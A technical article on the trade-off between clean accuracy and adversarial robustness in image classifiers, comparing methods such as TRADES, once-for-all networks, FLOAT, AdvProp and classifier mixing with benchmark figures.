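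Suppose that the true coefficients are (1, 0, 1) and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. The smallest fit is (0, 0, 1), which gets the first coefficient wrong. If we add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct answer is also 1, the smallest fit splits that answer equally between the first two coefficients and becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first coefficient is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was right, is now wrong.

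The effect on clean error depends on how much each input varies in new data. If the first two inputs have mean zero and variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · 10 = 2.75. With these coefficients, the extra example increases this error whenever the second variance is more than three times the first. One more correct example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all the coefficients and remove the error.

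This explanation assumes that the perturbations never change the correct answer and that the model can represent the true function. The second assumption rules out another explanation, that models are too simple to be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute that explanation to Nakkiran (2019) and consider it unlikely for deep networks, which can fit even random labels.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, the clean-accuracy gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as the number of labelled images increases. Tsipras and colleagues had reported what looks like the opposite on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few images and reduced it on the full dataset.

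Both observations can be correct if the drop in clean accuracy grows and then shrinks as training data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) that predicts this pattern for weak attackers. For attackers strong enough to change the correct answer, the same analysis predicts a drop that remains even with unlimited data. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so any claim that the drop there would eventually reach zero is an extrapolation.

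### Exact curves for linear regression

The frontier that Javanmard and colleagues traced for noisy linear regression shows how much cost remains even with unlimited data. Each point on it multiplies the true coefficients by a factor c between 0 and 1. If ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the noise variance and the scaled length of the true coefficients are both 1, their formulas become

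clean error = 1 + (1 − c)²,

adversarial error = clean error + ε²c² + 2·√(2/π)·ε·c·√(clean error).

The table gives the best c for four clean weights at ε = 0.5.

| Clean weight α | Factor c | Clean error | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 2.048 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 1.004 | 1.976 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.068 | 1.815 |
| 0 | 0.52 | 1.230 | 1.758 |

Clean error is at its minimum at c = 1, so a small reduction in c barely raises it but immediately lowers adversarial error. Weighting the two losses equally achieves about 80% of the possible reduction in adversarial error, with about 30% of the full increase in clean error. The compromise changes smoothly with α here, unlike in the two-classifier example.

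Javanmard and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, changing the training budget instead of the weight can produce every point on this curve. This result is stronger than the first-order argument about α and ε, but it applies only to linear regression.

The trade-off persists in this model, but not in that of Raghunathan and colleagues, because the two make different assumptions about the correct output. In this model, the target stays fixed when the attacker changes the inputs that determine it, so even the true coefficients make errors under attack. The result therefore applies to images only if an allowed perturbation can remove information that the best clean classifier needs. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) extends the analysis to correlated features and to attackers who shift the whole input distribution.

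### What more data has done to the gap

Unlabelled images can help if an ordinary network labels them first. Robust self-training does this, then trains a second network on the original and newly labelled images with both a clean and a robust loss. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the method's clean error is never higher than that of ordinary training.

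They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with extra images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised clean and adversarial accuracy for both robust methods. They also helped ordinary training, which reached 96.4% clean accuracy with them, compared with 91.8% for PGD training. That gap of 4.6 points is down from 7.9 without the extra images. Some of the improvement may come from other differences in training, because the results for PGD without extra images match those Mądry and colleagues published earlier.

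*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

Later networks used far more images, most of them synthetic. A 2019 network that Carmon and colleagues trained with unlabelled data has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, according to RobustBench. *Initial Query* reproduces the leaderboard from about 2024, where the best network has 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy. That network was trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images. A limited search found no copy of the leaderboard from 2025 or 2026, so the current record may well be higher.

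The leading network's clean accuracy was 93.27%, only about two points below the 95.2% for ordinary training in the table above. An ordinary network of the same size trained with the same synthetic images would probably exceed 95.2%, which would make the gap larger. The leading network also classified 22% of the test images correctly when clean but incorrectly under attack.

The synthetic images make the leaderboard harder to interpret. The two highest entries are marked as using no extra data, although each used 50 million generated images. If the generator reproduced near-copies of test images, or had learned from images outside the CIFAR-10 training set, the scores would overstate what is achievable with the original data alone. A limited search found no study that measured such an effect for these networks.

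### Larger networks

Yang and colleagues trained a smaller and a larger convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.1. With TRADES at its highest penalty weight, the smaller network reached 97.54% clean accuracy, 1.7 points lower than with ordinary training. The larger network reached 99.59%, slightly higher than with ordinary training. Under PGD-10, the larger network's accuracy was 98.73%, compared with 93.68% for the smaller one. The smaller network's drop in clean accuracy was therefore not inherent to the dataset.

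Network size probably doesn't explain all of the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, because the adversarially trained network already classified 93% of attacked training images correctly. Architecture also seems to matter less than data on CIFAR-10. In the 2024 copy of the leaderboard, the top two networks used the same number of synthetic images but different versions of a wide 70-layer architecture. Their clean accuracies differed by 0.02 points and their accuracies under AutoAttack by 0.38 points.

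### The dispute in 2026

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the trade-off to how adversarial training treats images near the decision boundary. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified images that the network classified correctly but would misclassify under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the perturbations on these images to that small budget, or removing them, hardly changed the network's final robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other images greatly weakened robustness.

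Because this experiment changed the perturbations for one group of images at a time, it is good evidence that standard adversarial training loses some clean accuracy unnecessarily. It doesn't show that all of the loss is avoidable. Even if the data force a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy, the tradeoff limits only classifiers that have reached the best attainable compromise. A method that starts below that compromise can improve one accuracy without harming the other. In the FastAT comparison on CIFAR-10, for example, some methods beat others on both accuracies.

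Researchers are also still trying to reduce the drop in clean accuracy. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) call the trade-off persistent and suggest that it has a structure within the network's weights. In a pretrained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the accumulated adversarial gradient. They propose training only those weights, so that the rest keep what the network learned before adversarial training.

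Their main intervention does not separate robustness from accuracy very well. Setting the selected 5% of weights to zero reduced accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. A network that misclassifies most clean images can't be robust on them, so the drop in clean accuracy would by itself account for much of the drop in robust accuracy. Zeroing a random 5% left clean accuracy at 81.83%, which shows that the selected weights matter to the network, but not that they matter specifically for robustness.

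## Are there better ways to set the balance than one fixed weight?

If standard adversarial training loses some clean accuracy unnecessarily, a different objective might recover it. A fixed α also fixes the trade-off during training, so trying another requires retraining. Some alternatives change what the adversarial term measures, and others let the user adjust the balance after training.

### TRADES

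In the best-known alternative, called TRADES, the adversarial term doesn't use the true label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the errors under attack into two kinds:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean inputs and 45.8% under PGD, so its clean error was 12.7% and its boundary error was at least 41.5%.

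Zhang and colleagues illustrated the conflict between clean error and boundary error with an example in which the input is a number between 0 and 1 and the label alternates over strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no clean errors, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error.

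Training cannot minimise these error counts directly, so TRADES replaces each with a smooth loss:

J(x) + β · max D(x, x′), where x′ ranges over the ε-box.

D measures how much the network's output probabilities differ between the clean and perturbed inputs, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Raghunathan and colleagues describe D as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. One version is Σ pᵢ·log(pᵢ/p′ᵢ), where pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the probabilities of class i for the clean and perturbed inputs. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

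The two-class case shows why such a penalty controls the boundary error. Let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the predicted class, and let φ be a decreasing, non-negative loss with φ(0) ≥ 1. If a correctly classified input x lies within ε of the boundary, some x′ in the box has f(x)·f(x′) ≤ 0, so φ(f(x)·f(x′)) is at least 1. The largest value of φ over the box is at least 1 for every such input and non-negative for all others, so its average over inputs is at least the boundary error.

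Zhang and colleagues also proved that their full bound on the robust error is as tight as possible for some data distributions. It can be looser on real data. In one case on a task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, the measured error was 0.57% and the bound was about 0.7 percentage points higher, which made it more than twice the error. They called the difference between the bound and the measured error on this task very small.

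### How this differs from mixing two label losses

The mixed objective penalises the rise in the label loss, J(x′) − J(x), with weight 1 − α. TRADES penalises output changes in either direction. The table compares the two quantities for logistic regression with ε = 0.5 and model weights whose absolute values sum to 1. The margin is positive when the clean prediction is correct.

| Clean margin | Largest rise in label loss | Largest KL divergence |
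|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.4 | 0.231 | 0.031 |
| −2 | 0.452 | 0.015 |

The label loss rises most on the misclassified input, whereas the divergence is greatest on the input near the boundary. In TRADES, inputs that the network already gets wrong therefore contribute less to the adversarial term, and the clean loss drives most of the training on them.

The values of β and 1 − α are not comparable. At a margin of 0.4, β would have to be about 7.5 for the TRADES penalty to equal the full rise in the label loss, so a β above 1 is not extreme. For small perturbations, the divergence also grows with ε², while the rise in the label loss grows with ε. Halving ε is therefore like dividing β by four in TRADES, but like halving the adversarial weight in the mixed objective.

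Zhang and colleagues also use a different attack. They add a tiny amount of random noise to the clean input and then take several signed steps, ten on CIFAR-10. The noise is necessary because the divergence is at its minimum when x′ = x, so its gradient there is zero and an FGSM step from the clean input would not move. The penalty doesn't use labels, so it also works on unlabelled images.

### What β does to accuracy

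Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, about 8/255, at ten values of β. These are eight of them.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As β increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a steadily smaller gain in robustness. Between β = 0.1 and β = 1, the gain is 4.2 points of accuracy under PGD-20. Between β = 3 and β = 5, it is less than half a point. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, the same range of β lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised accuracy under PGD-40 from 91.09% to 95.65%.

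Zhang and colleagues also compared TRADES with the mixed objective of Kurakin and colleagues, using a wide 34-layer network. The mixture reached 85.25% accuracy on clean images and 45.89% under PGD-20. TRADES reached 88.64% and 49.14% with β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% with β = 6. TRADES with β = 1 was better on both measures, but they reported only one setting of the mixture, and a different α or training budget might have improved its results.

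Later results give some reason to doubt that TRADES balances clean and adversarial accuracy better than ordinary PGD training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES at a penalty weight of 2 and measured 81.92% clean accuracy and 41.50% accuracy under PGD-20. Ordinary PGD training did better on both, with 84.07% and 43.10%. They also cite Gowal and colleagues (2020), who found that PGD training can reach trade-offs comparable to those of TRADES if the training budget is adjusted.

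The attack used for testing can also change which β looks better. When Zhang and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, the β = 1 network looked more robust than the β = 6 network (84.03% compared with 81.24%), but under PGD-20 it was 7.5 points less robust. Tuning β against the first attack, which was weaker, would therefore have selected the wrong network.

### Networks that take the weight as an input

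Comparing five values of α normally takes five training runs. The once-for-all method of Wang and colleagues (2020) instead trains a single network that takes α as an input along with the image.

1. Draw a weight α for each image, and encode it as a random vector that is nearly perpendicular to the vectors for other weights.
2. After every batch normalisation layer, use two small networks to turn this vector into a scale and a shift for each channel of the layer's output.
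3. Attack the image with PGD while the network is set to that α.
4. Update the network on α times the clean loss plus 1 − α times the adversarial loss.

At test time, the user changes α and the same network behaves differently.

The first version was much less accurate than networks trained for one weight. Wang and colleagues blamed the difference in batch normalisation statistics between α = 1 and lower weights, and gave the network one set of normalisation layers for α = 1 and another for every other weight. They then reported accuracies similar to those of the separately trained networks, and sometimes better. They also extended the method so that the user can trade accuracy for speed by choosing how many channels the network uses.

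Kundu and colleagues found drawbacks to this flexibility. The extra layers increased the storage for a ResNet-34 from about 21 to 31 megabytes. Changing the set of weights used in training also moved clean accuracy by up to 11 points and robust accuracy by up to 22 points. A user may therefore have to repeat training with different sets of weights, which is the kind of search the method was meant to avoid.

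Kundu and colleagues proposed a faster method, FLOAT, which needs no extra layers. It adds random noise to the network's weights, with a strength learned for each layer. Half of every batch is clean and passes through the original weights and one set of normalisation layers. The other half contains PGD-7 examples and passes through the noisy weights and a second set of normalisation layers. The two losses count equally. After training, the user moves between the two modes by changing the noise strength.

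On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 trained this way had 94.83% clean accuracy and 22.52% robust accuracy in its clean mode, and 89.1% clean accuracy and 56.71% robust accuracy in its robust mode. Training was up to 1.43 times as fast as with the once-for-all method. Kundu and colleagues attribute the speedup to the simpler architecture and to using only two training modes, but attacking only half of each batch probably helped too.

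FLOAT never trains on the settings between its two modes, and they don't form a smooth scale. At a noise setting of 0.2, switching from the adversarial normalisation layers to the clean ones raised clean accuracy by about 5 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 12, on average over five datasets. Much of the balance therefore depends on which normalisation layers are used. Random noise can also weaken gradient-based attacks without removing the damaging perturbations, so robust accuracy needs to be tested with a strong attack. Kundu and colleagues ran the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences, and FLOAT still outperformed PGD training with fixed weights.

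### One network for several budgets

Hou and Liu use the perturbation budget ε, instead of the loss weight, as an input to the network. Their threat conditional network (TCN) encodes ε as a set of sine and cosine values, and a small network converts these into a scale and a shift for each channel. This adds 4.6% to the parameters of a ResNet-18 and almost nothing to its running time. Each training example uses a budget drawn from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, where 0 means a clean input.

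The network's main results on CIFAR-10 are 93.85% accuracy on clean images and 45.16% under PGD-20 at 8/255. No single setting gives both, because Hou and Liu gave the network the correct budget before each test. The table shows the results when a user must choose the setting in advance.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| TCN set to 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
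| TCN set to 1/255 | 92.86% | 22.16% |
| TCN set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |
| PGD training at 8/255 only | 84.07% | 43.10% |

The TCN still beats the specialised network on both measures when set to 8/255. Under AutoAttack at that setting, however, the specialised network does better, reaching 31.29% to the TCN's 25.28%. The gap is larger with a wide 28-layer network, where the specialised version reaches 37.51% and the TCN 24.47%. Hou and Liu nevertheless write that the TCN matches or surpasses the best specialised network at every budget under all three of their attacks. Their specialised ResNet-18 is also a weak baseline, since Pan and Yao measured 44.33% under AutoAttack for multi-step training with the same architecture and budget.

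The share of training inputs that are clean acts much like α here. When Hou and Liu raised it from one fifth to one third, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77%, and its accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 rose from 43.45% to 44.85%. The wide network showed the usual trade-off when they raised the share from one fifth to one half. Its clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.91%, but its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.27% to 43.71%. The ResNet-18 result is therefore weak evidence that training more on clean inputs doesn't reduce robustness.

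Hou and Liu also tested text classification, using a BERT-based classifier that sorts news articles by topic. The attack replaced words with similar ones, and its budget limited how far the replacements could differ in meaning. Training without an attack gave 94.2% clean accuracy and 7.9% accuracy under attack at the largest budget, while training at the largest budget gave 93.1% and 23.3%. The conditional network reached 94.1% and 19.8%. Training against the attack lowered clean accuracy only slightly, but accuracy under attack stayed low. Results from a topic classifier are also a poor guide to language models that generate text.

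### Separate normalisation as a way to raise clean accuracy

Xie and Yuille gave clean and attacked images separate normalisation layers to keep a network trained on both robust. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) used the same technique to raise clean accuracy, in a method called AdvProp. They attack each batch of images through the adversarial normalisation layers, compute the clean loss through the main layers and the adversarial loss through the adversarial ones, and train on the sum. They discard the adversarial layers at test time.

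On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, rose by 7 points. Networks larger than EfficientNet-B4 gained at least 0.6 points on ordinary ImageNet images, while smaller ones gained at most 0.4. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger networks lose less from adversarial training.

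A simpler experiment suggests that the order in which a model sees attacked and clean images also matters. Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 on attacked images alone and got 78.2% clean accuracy, compared with 81.7% for ordinary training. Switching to clean images for the final epochs recovered 3.3 of the 3.5 lost points. For the larger B7, the same schedule gave a clean accuracy 0.3 points higher than ordinary training.

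AdvProp shows that training on attacked images can help a classifier on clean images if the activation statistics for the two kinds of image are kept separate. It doesn't show that a network can become more accurate and more robust to attacks at once, because the attacks were weak, changing each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps, and the reported tests used natural and distorted images, not adversarial ones.

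AdvProp is also slow. With a five-step attack, each batch needs five passes to compute the perturbations, one to train on the perturbed images and one to train on the clean images, compared with one pass in ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that accuracy fell sharply when training was shortened to offset the extra passes, and it proposed reducing the computation in the adversarial part of each update instead.

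### Combining two classifiers after training

The balance can also be set with no further training. Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, average the output probabilities of an ordinary classifier g and a robust classifier h:

(1 − r)·g(x) + r·h(x),

where r is the robust classifier's share. Unlike α, this weight applies to predictions, so a user can change it at any time.

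The mixture works because the two classifiers are confident on different inputs. A classifier's confidence can be measured by the gap between its top two class probabilities. In an experiment with two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the robust classifier's average gap was 0.768 when it was right under attack, but only 0.434 when it was wrong on a clean image. The ordinary classifier's average gap was 0.982 when it was right on a clean image.

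On a clean image with these average leads, where g is right, h is wrong, and they disagree over the same two classes, the mixture is right if (1 − r)·0.982 exceeds r·0.434, which holds for r below 0.69. On an attacked image where h is right and the attack has made g completely certain of a wrong class, the mixture is right if r·0.768 exceeds 1 − r, which holds for r above 0.57. Any r between 0.57 and 0.69 gets both images right. Real images vary around these averages, so the mixture still misclassifies some clean images and some attacked ones.

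Bai and colleagues used this reasoning to prove a guarantee. If r is at least one half and h's top class leads every other class by at least (1 − r)/r throughout the ε-box, no attack in the box can make the mixture's prediction differ from h's. This is because g can shift the comparison by at most 1 − r, and h's contribution is at least that large. The guarantee requires probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. Raw class scores are unbounded, so an attacked g could outweigh any h.

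Under a PGD-20 attack on the whole mixture at ε = 8/255, accuracy rose from near zero to more than 30% around r = 0.5, which is about two thirds of the robust classifier's own accuracy. Above 0.5, clean accuracy fell much more slowly. Attacking the mixture was the right test, because an attack on only one classifier would miss perturbations that exploit both. AutoAttack would be a stronger check. The method requires running two networks for every prediction.

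### Changing the balance during training

ExGrad, described earlier, recomputes the weights of its clean and adversarial gradients for every batch. Other methods treat individual images differently, and their designers disagree about which images need the most adversarial training. *Robust Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, lists two earlier methods that emphasise images near the decision boundary and three that reduce those images' weights or perturbations.

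The boundary experiment described in the previous section supports using smaller perturbations for images near the boundary. It cut the perturbation budget for those images to a tenth and left misclassified images unperturbed. To first order, cutting the budget to a tenth has the same effect as raising α from 0 to 0.9. The procedure therefore resembles setting α to 1 for misclassified images, 0.9 for those near the boundary and 0 for the rest, which no single α for all images could reproduce.

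The full method adds a consistency penalty. The method crops or alters an image in two different ways, attacks both versions, and blends the results. The penalty encourages the network's prediction on this blend to match the same blend of its predictions on the two clean versions. Wang and colleagues report a better trade-off than 14 related methods, but their boundary experiment is better evidence about weights because it has no extra penalty.

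### Choosing a weight

All of these methods still require choosing a balance, and a fixed weight remains the simplest option to test. The following procedure works for α and, with small changes, for β or r.

1. Fix ε for testing, based on what an attacker could plausibly change. Choosing it after seeing the results makes any network look good.
2. Train at several weights, including ordinary training and α = 0, with several seeds for each. Put more weights where robust accuracy changes fastest, which in the sweeps above was at small adversarial weights. It is also worth trying a few smaller training budgets at α = 0, since they can have nearly the same effect as a larger α.
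3. Monitor accuracy under a multi-step attack such as PGD-10 on held-out images, and record every collapse. Ten runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of 26%.
4. Test the networks with AutoAttack.
5. Plot clean accuracy against accuracy under AutoAttack. Discard any weight that another weight beats on both, unless the difference is within the spread between seeds.
6. Choose among the rest by the expected cost of errors.

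Single-step training needs monitoring more than once per epoch. Teymourian and colleagues propose PertAlign as a warning signal. It is the cosine similarity between the input gradients before and after the attack step, the same two gradients that SORA uses. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. A program that reacts automatically would have enough time to save the weights or switch to a stronger attack.

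For the last step, let q be the share of inputs that an attacker perturbs, and let c and a be the costs of an error on a clean input and on an attacked one. The expected cost per input is

(1 − q)·c·(clean error) + q·a·(robust error).

The table applies this formula, with equal costs, to the TRADES sweep. It also includes Hou and Liu's ordinarily trained ResNet-18, which had 95.09% accuracy on clean images and 0% under PGD-20.

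| Share of inputs attacked | Best setting | Errors per 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Ordinary training | 9.7 |
| 20% | β = 0.2 | 20.8 |
| 50% | β = 3 | 33.3 |
| 80% | β = 5 | 43.1 |

If errors on attacked inputs do ten times as much harm as errors on clean ones, the best setting when 5% of inputs are attacked changes from ordinary training to β = 2, with β = 1 almost as good. These figures use PGD-20. AutoAttack would lower the robust accuracies and could change which setting is best. The share of attacked inputs, q, also depends on the network, because people who profit from errors will attack more often if their attacks succeed.
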